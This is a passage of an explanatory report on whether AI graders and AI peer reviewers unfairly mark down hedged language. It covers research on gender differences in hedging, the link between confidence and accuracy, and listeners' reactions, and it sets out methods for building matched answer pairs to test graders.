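where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For hedges, 0.15 ÷ 1.414 is 0.106, and Φ(0.106) is 0.542, or about 54%. If women and men hedged equally, the chance would be 50%. The interval of 0.02 to 0.29 corresponds to a range from 51% to 58%.

Under the same assumptions, a person's hedging barely helps to predict their gender. In a group with equal numbers of women and men, the best strategy for guessing from hedging alone would be to guess "woman" for everyone above the midpoint between the women's and men's averages. At a *d* of 0.15, this would be right about 53% of the time.

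The 54% illustrates the size of the gap but isn't a precise forecast for any particular set of answers, because real hedge counts don't follow a bell curve. Many short answers contain no hedges, so two people will often tie, and a few people hedge a great deal.

### Students, laboratories and longer conversations

Leaper and Robnett also compared different kinds of study, using all forms of tentative language because there were too few results for hedges alone.

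| Comparison | Larger gap (*d*) | Smaller gap (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Undergraduates, 0.31 | Other adults, 0.10 |
| Where they talked | Laboratory, 0.28 | Elsewhere, 0.09 |
| Length of conversation | Over 10 minutes, 0.37 | Up to 10 minutes, 0.19 |
| Number of people | Groups, 0.43 | Pairs, 0.18 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, and the one for group size narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.08). The gap was no smaller in later studies, at 0.25 for those published from 1992 on and 0.21 for those published earlier.

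The first two rows can't show whether being a student and being studied in a laboratory each widen the gap between men and women. All 23 undergraduate samples came from laboratories, compared with only four of the 16 samples of other adults, so either cause alone would make the gap larger both among students and in laboratories. Separating the two would take studies of students outside the laboratory, and the collection contained none.

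Whichever explanation is right, the low figures are more relevant to hiring, because many applicants are not undergraduates and none are in a research laboratory. An interview is often a conversation between two people, which also suggests a small gap, but it usually lasts longer than ten minutes, which suggests a larger one. A gap of about 0.1 across all forms of tentative language would be a reasonable starting guess. Leaper and Robnett studied only face-to-face speech, so this figure is more speculative for written answers.

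### Status, warmth and topic

If women hedge because they have less power, the gap should be wider when women talk with men than when women talk with women and men with men. In their meta-analysis, Leaper and Robnett found the opposite tendency, with a *d* of 0.21 in mixed conversations and 0.37 in same-gender ones. They took this as support for the view that tentative language expresses sensitivity to other people, which girls learn to value more than boys do.

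The comparison is too weak to settle this. Only five samples, totaling 209 people, were same-gender, and the interval around their average runs from −0.12 to 0.87. Two studies in the appendix also have conflicting results for hedges specifically. In a 1990 study by Linda Carli, the gap was 0.31 in mixed pairs and zero in same-gender pairs, as the power explanation predicts. In a 1988 study by Mulac and colleagues, women hedged more than men in same-gender pairs (0.29) but less than men in mixed pairs (−0.34).

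How people hedge may depend on the listener's status as well as their own. Dixon and Foster suggest that their students said "sort of" more tentatively to men because of men's higher social status. If this is right, the interviewer's gender could change how much candidates hedge, and a transcript from one interviewer might not represent interviews by others.

The topic can even reverse the gender difference. According to UC Davis' *Women Are Sort of More Tentative Than Men, Aren't They?*, communication researcher Nicholas Palomares asked nearly 300 undergraduates to write e-mails on topics such as changing a flat tire, buying make-up or choosing a good restaurant. He told each student the recipient's name and gender, and counted hedges, disclaimers and tag questions together.

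Palomares found that women were more tentative about tires and men about make-up, especially when writing to someone of the other gender. He found no gender difference on neutral topics such as restaurants. He concluded that some topics make people think of themselves as women or men, and that they become tentative when the topic doesn't fit their gender.

Knowledge might explain part of this pattern, since a student who has never changed a tire has good reason to write "I think". The two explanations lead to different expectations for interviews about software, which many people regard as a masculine subject. If stereotypes cause the hedging, women who know the material well may still hedge more than equally skilled men. If lack of knowledge causes it, trained male and female engineers should hedge about equally. We can't tell from the experiment which to expect, because the students were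 not experts in tires or make-up.

### The studies behind the interview benchmark

Kharchenko and colleagues say that women hedge more "across cultures and contexts". The averages they quote for women and men in job interviews come from Olof Arnell's *Hedging in a Job Interview Setting* (2020), which they list as a PhD thesis at Mälardalen University in Sweden. They give no sample size or significance test. Anyone relying on the figures would need to check the thesis for these details and confirm that it is a doctoral thesis, since university theses range from undergraduate to doctoral work.

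Kharchenko and colleagues also quote Arnell's rates for lexical verbs, such as "think" and "believe". Subtracting these from the totals shows that the overall gap combines two differences in opposite directions, one in lexical verbs and one in all other hedges.

| Hedges per 1,000 words | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical verbs | 10.95 | 6.96 | +3.99 |
| All other hedges | 11.15 | 13.36 | −2.21 |
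| Total | 22.10 | 20.32 | +1.78 |

Women used lexical verbs as hedges 57% more often than men. Men used the remaining hedges, which include adverbs and modal verbs, about 20% more often than women. If these averages are typical, a grader that marks down only "I think" would affect women more, and one that marks down only "might" and "probably" would affect men more. The benchmark's answers mix all these kinds of hedge, so its single penalty can't show which group would lose more.

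The gap in lexical verbs is also less likely to be a fluke. If every hedge were an independent event, each group would need to speak about 51,000 words for a difference of 1.78 to be statistically significant, but only about 4,300 for the difference of 3.99 in lexical verbs. Both figures are too low in practice, because some people hedge much more than others and a few speakers can strongly affect a group's rate.

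*Gendered verbal behaviour in gatekeeping encounters*, a bachelor's thesis from Stockholm University, also studied job interviews. It compared women's and men's turn length, boosters, hedges, fillers and pauses in 40 interviews, and found no statistically significant difference in most of these features. The thesis suggests that the female interviewer may have encouraged less typically gendered speech, or that younger people speak in less gendered ways. A simpler explanation is that the sample was small. If the true *d* were 0.15, a study of 20 women and 20 men would find a significant difference less than one time in ten.

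The benchmark's use of Schmauss and Kilian (2023) is harder to defend. Kharchenko and colleagues cite the study for the claim that women's greater hedging persists "even when controlling for confidence levels and domain expertise". But Schmauss and Kilian found that women and men used modal verbs at similar rates. They analyzed transcripts of a US presidential commission on bioethics with five women and seven men. All 12 were experts, which partly controls for expertise, but the transcripts don't measure how confident each speaker felt.

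Women on the commission used 19.8 modal verbs per 1,000 words and men used 18.5, but the difference was not significant. Both rates were far above the 11.3 in a large collection of general American English. Scientists have professional reasons to hedge, and Schmauss and Kilian suggest that these lead men to hedge more than they otherwise would.

Their total includes verbs that few people would call hedges, such as "will" and "must". Adding up their figures for smaller sets of verbs changes which group has the higher total.

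| Modal verbs counted, per 1,000 words | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 19.8 | 18.5 |
| "Would", "could", "might" and "may" | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| "Might" and "may" | 2.5 | 3.3 |

The men used more of the verbs that most clearly weaken a claim, while the women used more of "can", "will" and "should". Schmauss and Kilian report that such differences for individual verbs were statistically significant, but their test treated the words as independent even though they came from only 12 people. The commission's chair, Amy Gutmann, spoke 40% of all the members' words and about three-fifths of the women's. Much of what she said was opening sessions, introducing guests and explaining procedure, so the women's figures depend heavily on how she ran the meetings.

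### Writing, politics and other languages

The evidence on writing is thinner than that on speech. Zwahr-Castro, Huerta and Kamal (2020), in *Gender Differences in Hedge Word Use in Psychology Dissertation Abstracts*, report that female authors used more hedge words than male authors. They presented this at a conference, and their summary gives no figures, so we can't tell from it how large the difference was.

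*Male and female styles in 17th century correspondence* (Palander-Collin, 1999) also found that women used "I think" more often than men, in both more and less intimate personal letters. The women used more first- and second-person pronouns too, and more of other first-person verbs like "think". Their letters may simply have been more personal in style, so their higher rate of "I think" need not indicate doubt.

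The letters, Kohn's debates and Arnell's interviews together suggest that "I think" is more likely to be a gendered hedge than modal verbs are. However, women used more modal verbs as hedges in Janzen and colleagues' small sample of coding conversations.

Results from other public settings are mixed. In a collection of 22 press conference speeches by US politicians, men hedged more than women. Men also hedged slightly more in a set of Arabic television interviews. On a Libyan television program, women hedged more, and both women and men hedged more when speaking to men, much as Dixon and Foster's students did with "sort of". The Libyan figures come from two episodes with four speakers each. *Hedging in Iranian English language teachers' spoken language* (Tajik and Ramezani, 2018) compared four instructors. Samples this small can't establish how women and men hedge in a whole country.

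Leaper and Robnett wanted to test whether the gap varies with culture, ethnicity or social class, but the studies they collected were not diverse enough. Their average therefore doesn't justify a claim about women everywhere. A developer checking a grader of Arabic or Norwegian answers would need evidence in that language, because a gender difference in how often English speakers say "I think" may not hold for the translated phrase.

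Second-language writers and speakers also complicate this check. Johansen (2020), in *Hedging in spoken conversations by Norwegian learners of English*, notes that hedging is hard to master and that learners tend to underuse it, often relying on a few familiar expressions. A penalty for hedging might then fall more heavily on native speakers. This difference in hedging could also distort a comparison by gender. If most of the women in a set of answers were native speakers and most of the men were not, the women would probably hedge more even if gender had no effect.

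### Measuring the gap in the answers to be graded

Because the results vary so much, the best evidence for a particular grader would come from the answers it will grade. A tester who has a sample of these answers and knows each respondent's gender can count the hedges directly. The tester should count the same expressions used in the matched pairs and count "I think" separately, because combining it with "might" and "could" may hide gender differences that run in opposite directions.

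The tester should calculate each person's hedging rate, then average the rates separately for women and men. Pooling all the words in each group would give the most talkative people the most influence, as happened with the bioethics commission. Individual rates also show the spread, which is needed to calculate *d*. Comparing people who answered the same questions and applied for jobs at the same level helps avoid mistaking the effects of topic or status for those of gender.

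The main obstacle is the number of people required. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true *d* of 0.15 at the usual threshold for significance, a study needs about 700 women and 700 men. A *d* of 0.23 would require about 300 of each. With 100 of each, an observed gap of 0.15 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.13 to 0.43, so men might hedge slightly more or women considerably more. Large employers and testing companies may have answers from enough people, but few academic studies of hedging have had samples close to the required size.

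## Deciding whether hedging should affect the grade

A tester who has shown that women hedge more in a set of answers still has to decide whether a lower mark for hedging would be a mistake. A spelling test can fairly take off marks for misspelled words even if one group makes more of these errors, but taking off marks for "I think" in a chemistry quiz is harder to defend. Whether a hedge should count depends on what the grade is for, so the answer differs between a quiz, a forecast and a job interview.

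### Construct-irrelevant variance

In testing, a construct is the quality a test is meant to measure, such as knowledge of chemistry. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores that comes from some other consistent influence. The psychologist Samuel Messick gave the example of a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading. Slow readers get lower marks than their knowledge deserves, and adding more such questions doesn't help, because they lose marks on those too.

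A hedging penalty adds variance in the same way. If hedging is unrelated to the other qualities of an answer, the amount is

variance from hedging = *h* × (1 − *h*) × penalty²

where *h* is the share of answers that hedge. With half the answers hedged and the interview benchmark's average penalty of 0.666 marks, this comes to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.666², or 0.11. If the marks have a standard deviation of 1, their total variance is also 1, so hedging accounts for about 11% of it. The formula can't show whether that 11% is irrelevant. An employer grading knowledge of databases would want to remove it, while one grading how well candidates explain a decision to customers might want to keep some of it.

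Messick also warned against leaving out part of the construct. A grader that ignores every hedge makes this mistake whenever the difference between "will" and "might" is part of the answer.

### A factual answer with a known key

Suppose a quiz asks for the first prime number above 50, and a student writes, "I think it's 53." If the rubric rewards only correct answers, the student should get full marks. This is the easiest case for a hedging test, because any penalty is an error.

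However, the hedge must not change the answer itself. A grader could fairly mark down "It's around 53", which is a worse answer to this question, and "It might be 51 or 53", which doesn't choose between a wrong number and the right one.

Even if "I think" suggests the student was guessing, a grader with a key can tell whether the answer is right without that clue. A teacher who wants students to know when they are unsure can reward that by asking for a confidence rating with each answer. The marks would then have to take confidence into account for wrong answers as well as right ones, so that a student who hedged a wrong answer did better than one who stated it as fact.

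Many AI graders have no answer key. When a grader can't check a technical answer, hedging might be a useful clue to whether the answer is correct, but only if people hedge more when they are wrong.

### Whether hedges predict accuracy

Much of the evidence comes from eyewitness research, where experimenters stage the crime and so know who did it. Palo Alto University's *Making Determinations About the Accuracy of Eyewitnesses' Identifications of Criminal Suspects* summarises an experiment that Smalarz, Yang and Wells published in 2021. They showed 4,795 people a video of a mock crime, then a lineup that might or might not include the culprit. Witnesses gave their confidence as a number or in their own words, and 456 other people translated the words into numbers.

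The words predicted accuracy about as well as the numbers did. Among witnesses whose stated or translated confidence was at least 80%, about 95% of suspect identifications were correct. *Assessing the Effect of Eyewitness Identification Confidence Assessment Method*, a review that also presents new data, reports that studies have consistently found no significant difference between the methods.

Hedged words are easy to misread, though. Witnesses who put their confidence at 80% or more described themselves as anything from "absolutely" to "somewhat" confident, and people estimating their confidence from those words tended to guess too low, even when they read only a summary without the witness's pauses and "ums". They underestimated the confidence of accurate and inaccurate witnesses alike, so the words still helped to tell the two apart. Wording also varies widely. In *Variability in verbal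 eyewitness confidence*, Pennekamp, Mansour and Batstone (2024) collected 781 different responses from 1,099 identifications and reduced them to 132 distinct statements.

How well wording predicts accuracy also depends on the speaker. In *The language of accurate and inaccurate eyewitnesses*, Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and Dodson (2022) used machine learning to predict accuracy from witnesses' wording. The wording added information that numerical ratings and response times did not provide, but it was more informative for witnesses who were good at recognizing faces than for those who were bad at it.

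Older results were less encouraging. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite a 1984 review in which 18 of 31 studies found no significant correlation between confidence and accuracy, although 73% of police officers in one survey believed there was one. Some of those studies may have been too small to detect a link. Gary Wells, who co-wrote the 1984 review, and John Wixted later argued that confidence is informative only when witnesses first make an identification, before other influences can affect their memory, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*.

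The witnesses in the 2021 experiment were answering a question about how sure they were. An engineer who says "I think I would add an index" without being asked that question may be using "I think" out of politeness or habit. The eyewitness studies therefore give a grader some reason to take "I'm not sure about this" seriously, but much less reason to deduct marks for a passing "I think" or "sort of".

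### Forecasts and scientific claims

In a forecast, the stated uncertainty is part of the answer. A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a project has a 70% chance of finishing on time. A forecaster who says 70% has a squared error of (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if it does and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. The average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. A forecaster who says the project will certainly finish on time has a squared error of 0 or 1, which averages 0.30. The unhedged forecast is worse, so a grader that gave it a higher grade would be rewarding overconfidence.

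In the 1990s, the linguist Ken Hyland described hedging as a normal and useful part of scientific writing. Hedges let researchers state a claim no more strongly than the evidence allows, and protect the researchers if the claim turns out to be wrong. They also leave room for colleagues to disagree, which makes a new claim easier for the field to accept. A rubric for accuracy should reward hedges that reflect the evidence. Hedges that show courtesy to colleagues should affect the grade only if the rubric covers the conventions of the field.

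If a trial with 40 patients finds weak evidence of a benefit, "The drug may reduce deaths" is a better sentence than "The drug reduces deaths". But "Smoking causes lung cancer" is better than "Smoking may cause lung cancer", because the evidence is overwhelming. A good grader would prefer the hedged sentence in the first pair and the plain one in the second, rather than rate both versions equally. The AI reviewers that favored high-confidence rewrites of research papers may therefore have been rewarding exaggeration, at least where the original papers described their evidence accurately.

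### How listeners react in court

It is harder to decide whether hedging should affect the grade in a job interview scored on communication, because its effect on a listener may be part of what the employer wants to measure. Several experiments have tested how people react to hedged speech, and these have inspired many tests of AI graders.

The best-known study began with more than 150 hours of recordings from criminal trials in Durham, North Carolina, in 1974. *The Power of Language* (Conley, O'Barr and Lind, 1978) describes a style that combined hedges with hesitations, polite forms such as "sir", a questioning tone and intensifiers. Poor and uneducated witnesses used it most, and women used it more than men. O'Barr and Atkins called this style "powerless language" in their reply to Robin Lakoff.

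The researchers then had two actors, a man and a woman, each record a witness's testimony in this style and in a "powerful" style. The testimony concerned a collision between a car and an ambulance, and both versions gave the same facts. Ninety-six students each heard one of the four tapes and rated the witness from −5 to +5.

| Rating | Woman, powerful | Woman, powerless | Man, powerful | Man, powerless |
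|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 2.09 |
| Truthful | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| Competent | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Intelligent | 2.57 | −0.23 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| Trustworthy | 3.04 | 1.65 | 3.48 | 2.00 |

The powerless style lowered these ratings by an average of 1.8 points for the woman and 1.6 for the man. Both drops are large, but we can't tell from them whether listeners were harsher on the woman, because the researchers deliberately gave the man a milder version of the style. They thought some of the original female witness's mannerisms would sound abnormal from a man.

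The experiment is also weak evidence about hedges, because the tapes differed in other ways. The woman's powerless tape had 22 hedges and her powerful one had 2, but the powerless tape also had 60 more hesitations and 35 more intensifiers, and it ran two minutes longer. Hedges made up only about a sixth of the features added to her powerless tape and a fifth of those added to the man's.

Other publications from the same program don't add much independent support. According to *Effects of Job Stereotype, Applicant Gender, and Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles* (McFarland, 2007), Erickson and colleagues reported in 1978 on 152 students who heard or read such testimony, and O'Barr and Atkins reported on 96 listeners and 56 readers. Those two groups total 152, so all three publications probably describe the same people. On the tapes, the powerful style raised the damages that students recommended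 whether the witness was a man or a woman. In the transcripts, which are more relevant to graders that work from text, it raised them only when the witness was a woman. *"Powerful/Powerless" language in court* (2002) later criticized the program's methods and disputed its claims about the effect of powerless speech.

Later experiments came closer to isolating the effect of hedges. In *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987), Hosman and Wright varied hedges and hesitations separately and found that witnesses seemed most authoritative and attractive when they used few of either. In an earlier study that McFarland describes, they gave 166 students testimony with either 12 to 15 hedges or none. Heavy hedging made witnesses less attractive, and women who hedged heavily seemed less credible than men who did. A 2006 experiment with 148 students compared hedges, tag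 questions, intensifiers and plain speech. Students rated the hedged testimony lowest and the testimony with intensifiers highest, although the Duke researchers had counted both as powerless speech.

Conley and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a warning to some mock jurors that certain people habitually say "I think that" or "It seems to me" and are not necessarily unsure or evasive. The warning did not significantly reduce the penalty. For the male witness, the gap in how much jurors believed him was 0.94 points with standard instructions and 2.00 with the warning. The interview benchmark's similar instruction to AI graders also had little effect on average.

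### How interviewers react

*Employment Interview Outcomes and Speech Style Effects* (Parton, Siltanen, Hosman and colleagues, 2002) tested hedging in job interviews. According to McFarland, 185 students and 153 professionals who regularly interviewed people heard recordings of an applicant for an entry-level bank job. The powerless version added 15 hedges and 15 hesitations to a 460-word script. This is about 33 hedges per 1,000 words of the original script, compared with 20 to 22 in the real interviews the benchmark cites.

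Listeners rated applicants with the powerful style as more competent and more employable. The professionals rated the powerless style lower on competence, but the students didn't distinguish between the two. Professionals may have learned from experience that hesitant applicants do worse at work, or they may have learned a convention about how applicants should sound. The applicant gave the same information in both styles, so the difference in the professionals' competence ratings had to come from the delivery.

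The effect of a style can also depend on the speaker's aim. Bradac and Mulac (1984) had 31 students rate interviewees' messages, each with a different language feature. In McFarland's account, hedges ranked fifth of seven for power, below polite forms and intensifiers but above tag questions and hesitations. In a second study, they asked how well each form suited a speaker who wanted to seem authoritative or sociable, and the speaker's aim affected the ratings.

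The kind of work matters as well. Fragale (2006), also in McFarland's review, had 124 people work with a scripted computer partner that they believed was a person. Participants gave more status to a partner who spoke powerfully when the task required little cooperation, and to one who spoke tentatively when it required a lot. An employer can't assume that direct speech is a sign of leadership in every job.

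### When the listener's gender changes the result

In some experiments, men and women reacted to the same speech in opposite ways. Carli (1990), in *Gender, Language, and Influence*, observed pairs of people discussing a topic they disagreed on. Women who spoke tentatively had more influence over men and less over other women. Men had the same influence whether or not they spoke tentatively.

Carli then played 120 listeners recordings of a man or a woman delivering the same persuasive message, either tentatively or assertively. The woman again persuaded men more and women less when she spoke tentatively, while the man was equally persuasive either way. If these listeners had been grading the speakers on persuasiveness, the women would have given the woman a lower grade for hedging, and the men would have given her a higher one.

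More than two decades later, Bongiorno, Bain and David, in *If you're going to be a leader, at least act like it!*, found a different pattern in Australia. In one study, 167 people read a politician's speech on climate change, and in another, 66 students listened to a student advocate argue for higher tuition fees. Tentative women were less likable and less influential than both assertive women and tentative men. Male and female participants both reacted this way, and whether a man was tentative or assertive again made no significant difference.

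Bongiorno and colleagues conclude that people have come to accept assertive women leaders and now penalize tentative ones. That may be right, but their studies also differ from Carli's in country and topic, and the second study had only about eight people for each combination of speaker, style and listener. In both sets of experiments, listeners judged women's tentative speech by a standard they didn't apply to men's.

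### Using human grades as the standard

Developers often check an AI grader by comparing its marks with those of human graders. Agreement can't show that the AI grader treats hedges fairly, because it may react to them the same way people do.

The choice of human graders would also affect the standard. Parton's professionals would have supported a competence penalty for hedging, but the students would not have. Carli's male and female listeners would have disagreed with each other as grading panels. A developer who wants to grade technical content could have people mark each answer with the hedges removed, so that their reaction to style doesn't affect the standard.

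Human reactions are more relevant when the job is to influence people, as in sales, but even then they may reflect prejudice. If customers accept "I think" from a salesman but not from a saleswoman, a grader trained to predict their reactions will learn to treat the two differently.

### Honest caution and useful directness

People who object to penalizing hedges point out that a hedge is often accurate. An engineer who isn't certain that an index will help should say so, and a grader that takes off marks for it encourages candidates to claim more than they know. Penalizing hedges may also reward coaching. Conley and colleagues advise lawyers to have witnesses rehearse their testimony, which can remove hedges without changing what a witness saw.

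They also object that hedging is a learned style and that graders have no good reason to treat another style as the correct one. Leaper and Robnett describe the feminist scholar Dale Spender's complaint that Lakoff used men's speech as the standard for judging women's. Women's forms of speech may have their own uses, such as keeping others engaged in a conversation. Conley and colleagues worried that low-status witnesses would have less chance of a fair hearing in court because of how they talk.

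Some jobs, however, require people to commit themselves. During an outage, an engineer who says "Maybe we could sort of look at restarting the server at some point" leaves colleagues unsure whether to act. An employer can reasonably prefer someone who makes a clear recommendation. Conley and colleagues also accept that reacting to a witness's style can serve justice when the style reflects whether the witness is telling the truth.

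Defining "directness" in the rubric resolves much of this disagreement. "I think we should restart the server now" contains a hedge, but it is still a clear recommendation that colleagues can act on. A grader that rewards clear recommendations should not mark it down.

A harder dispute concerns graders that use hedging as a sign of how much a candidate knows. Such a sign can be accurate on average and still be unfair to a group. Suppose two equally large groups of candidates both answer correctly 70% of the time. Group A hedges 20% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones, while group B hedges 40% of its correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones. In both groups, hedged answers are more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. Across all candidates, 54% of hedged answers and 80% of unhedged ones are correct. A grader that relied on those averages would expect group A to be right 73%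 of the time and group B 67%, although both are right 70% of the time.

These invented groups differ much more than women and men do on average, so a real gap from this cause would probably be smaller. But the example shows that to justify a penalty, the employer would need evidence both that hedges predict accuracy and that a hedge means the same thing from a woman as from a man.

### Writing down the answer first

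Before running a test, the tester should write down what the rubric rewards, then decide for each pair whether the hedge changes anything on that list. For example, whether the two versions of the database engineer's answer should get the same grade depends on the rubric.

| What the rubric rewards | What the hedges change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the right remedy | Nothing, since both versions recommend an index | No difference |
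| Describing the fault exactly | "Sort of reading every row" blurs a true statement | Hedged version slightly lower |
| Promising no more than the evidence supports | "Could cut the search time" allows for cases where an index won't help | Hedged version higher |
| Giving advice that a colleague can act on | Very little, since "I think I would add an index" is still advice | Little or no difference |

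The hedges in this answer have different effects, so a single score for the pair would be hard to interpret under the second or third rubric. The tester could test for an unjustified penalty with "I think" alone, and put "could" and "sort of" in separate pairs.

A vague rubric requires more work from the tester. The interview benchmark's criteria of "clarity, relevance, and depth" don't settle whether "I think" makes an answer less clear, so the tester would have to ask the employer or state an interpretation. Either way, the tester should write down the decision before scoring any answers. Once the scores are in, a critic can too easily call any penalty bias, and the grader's developer can too easily call it high standards.

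## Writing answer pairs that differ only in hedging

As the interview benchmark shows, it is hard to write two versions of an answer that differ only in hedging. Writing sound pairs takes seven steps:

1. Fix the content of the answer.
2. Choose the hedges.
3. Decide how many to use.
4. Write the two versions.
5. Check that both have the same content.
6. Check that their style differs only in hedging.
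7. Have people who don't know the purpose of the test confirm both.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues took most of these steps in their October 2026 study of AI peer reviewers. Their results are good evidence that heavy hedging lowers scores. However, the researchers report no check by human readers, and some of their rewrites changed more than the style.

### The 2026 peer-review study

The researchers began with 504 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They drew 12 accepted and 12 rejected papers at random from each of its 21 subject areas, then removed the authors' names and the appendices.

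Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four ways. The low-confidence version had more hedges and fewer boosters, and the high-confidence version had the reverse. The native-style version used a wider range of vocabulary and sentence structures, which earlier research associates with native speakers of English, and the non-native-style version used a narrower range. The prompts for all four versions prohibited grammatical errors.

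Six AI reviewers then scored the papers from 1 to 10, seeing one version at a time. The table's last column gives the percentage of papers whose high-confidence version scored higher, followed by the percentage whose low-confidence version did. The rest were ties.

| AI reviewer | Original | High-confidence | Low-confidence | High minus low | Higher score for high / low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
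| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 0.14 | 20% / 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 0.41 | 40% / 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 0.22 | 36% / 27% |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 0.51 | 52% / 9% |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 0.31 | 36% / 10% |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 0.78 | 55% / 19% |

All six reviewers favored the high-confidence versions, by an average of about 0.4 points. With Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores and an acceptance threshold of 4.5, 21.0% of papers passed only in their high-confidence version, and 2.8% only in their low-confidence version. In separate marks, all six rated the high-confidence versions higher on soundness, significance and evidence, but only three rated them higher on clarity. The reviewers apparently treated confident wording as a sign of better research.

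Claude also rewrote the native-style and non-native-style versions but left their confidence much closer to the original, which makes them a useful comparison. Their average scores differed by no more than about 0.1 for any reviewer, and no difference was statistically significant. The amount of rewriting can't explain this, because Claude altered about 43% of the sentences in the native-style versions and only 28% in the low-confidence ones.

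Macharla Vasu and colleagues also checked that this comparison could detect a bias. They told the reviewers to give substantial weight to linguistic style when reviewing 126 of the papers. Four of the six reviewers then significantly favored native-style writing. Qwen3 VL and GLM 4.7 did not, so their earlier null results are less informative.

The wording of the review prompt might also have caused the penalty. The standard prompt included an instruction not to give "unwarranted benefit of the doubt to vague or unconvincing sections", which might encourage reviewers to mark down hedges. The researchers therefore gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a shorter prompt without that warning, again on 126 papers. The model scored the high-confidence version higher for 35% of papers and the low-confidence version higher for 4%, compared with 36% and 4% with the standard prompt. With an even shorter prompt, the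 figures were 41% and 6%. The warning evidently didn't cause this model's preference, but the researchers report no such check for the other five models.

### Fixing the content

Before writing either version, the tester should list every claim the answer will make. The database engineer's answer makes four: the fix is to add an index, the index belongs on the column the query searches, the search time is expected to fall, and the search is slow because the database reads every row. Both versions should make all four claims and no others. Without a list, a writer can easily put a fact in one version and leave it out of the other, as happened in the interview benchmark's sample pairs.

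In the peer-review study, the content came from the papers. Claude was prompted to keep every number, citation and technical term, and about the same length. It rewrote each section without seeing the others, so it couldn't bring in material from elsewhere in the paper.

Some statements sound strange when hedged, such as "I think my degree is in computer science." *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem with using GPT-4o to make answers more positive or more negative. One answer was a neutral question about whether the user wanted to fold clothes to the same size or into perfect squares. After two rewrites, the options were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". A grader that marked such a sentence down might be reacting to its oddness. Testers should therefore use claims that a competent person might naturally hedge, such as recommendations,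 estimates and explanations.

### Choosing the hedges

Hedges like "I think" are the safest choice for most pairs because they don't change the claim. Other phrases look equally harmless but can change it. Kharchenko and colleagues treated "I know how to use Python and SQL" and "I'm fairly comfortable using Python and SQL" as equivalent in the prompt meant to reduce bias in their interview graders. But someone who is fairly comfortable with Python may well be less skilled than someone who knows it, and an employer could reasonably give the second answer a lower mark.

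Verbs of trying cause the same trouble, as "I try to" did in the interview benchmark. Macharla Vasu and colleagues illustrate their method by rewriting passages from their own paper. In the low-confidence versions, "preserving" the content of a paper became "seeking to preserve" it, and "evaluate" became "attempt to assess". The high-confidence version of one passage instead strengthened a claim, changing the requirement that a rewrite *should* preserve the scientific content into the result that it *does*.

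These changes probably stem from a conflict in the low-confidence prompt, which required Claude to "leave greater room for alternative interpretations" without altering the strength of any claim. In a research paper, leaving more room for other interpretations weakens the claim, so a careful reviewer has some reason to mark down a hedge that the evidence doesn't justify. This is less of a problem in interview answers, because adding "I think" seldom changes a recommendation.

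The tester also has to keep boosters out of the unhedged version or test them separately. Macharla Vasu and colleagues did the latter. They used word lists and simple rules to edit the confidence versions of all 504 papers, then had three of the reviewers score the edited papers. Each cell below gives the percentage of papers that scored higher after the edit, then the percentage that scored lower.

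| Edit | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add hedges to the high-confidence version | 7% / 23% | 6% / 39% | 26% / 40% |
| Remove boosters from the high-confidence version | 14% / 15% | 14% / 23% | 28% / 31% |
| Add boosters to the low-confidence version | 7% / 21% | 12% / 23% | 22% / 37% |

Adding hedges significantly lowered all three reviewers' scores, while removing boosters significantly changed only Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores. On their own, these two results suggest that hedges cause most of the difference.

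In the last row, adding boosters significantly lowered scores for all three models, the opposite of what we would expect if reviewers like confident writing. Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that the effect of boosters depends on the context. Scores probably fell because a rule inserted the boosters, and adding "clearly" to a sentence full of "may" and "appears" makes it clumsy or contradictory. The hedges in the first row also came from rules, so clumsiness could have lowered those scores too. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the net losses from added hedges (16 and 14 percentage points) were about the same as those from added boosters (14 and 15). Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a much larger net loss from hedges (33 points) than from boosters (11).

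A third version containing neutral filler would help separate these explanations. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used this kind of control to study why models favor sentences containing "rather than". It tested four reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. All four scored a sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than without it, but a different clause of the same length produced most of the same gain, so the models were largely rewarding extra text.

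Length could hide a hedging penalty in the same way, because "I think" makes an answer longer. The filler version of the database answer might begin "In practice I would add an index". Comparing the filler and hedged versions would then show the effect of the hedge with length held constant.

### Deciding how many hedges to use

Claude raised the hedging rate about ninefold, from 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words in the original papers to 13.6 in the low-confidence versions. The high-confidence versions had 0.8, which is much closer to the originals. The study is good evidence of how AI reviewers treat papers with far more hedges than is usual for the field, but it doesn't show how large the penalty is for hedging two or three times as often as colleagues do. The penalty might grow steadily with each hedge, or reviewers might ignore hedges until there are enough to be distracting.

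In the rule-edited papers, raising the hedging rate from 0.7 to 7.0 was enough to lower scores, which suggests the penalty doesn't require a rate as high as 13.6. But even 7.0 is more than four times the rate in the originals.

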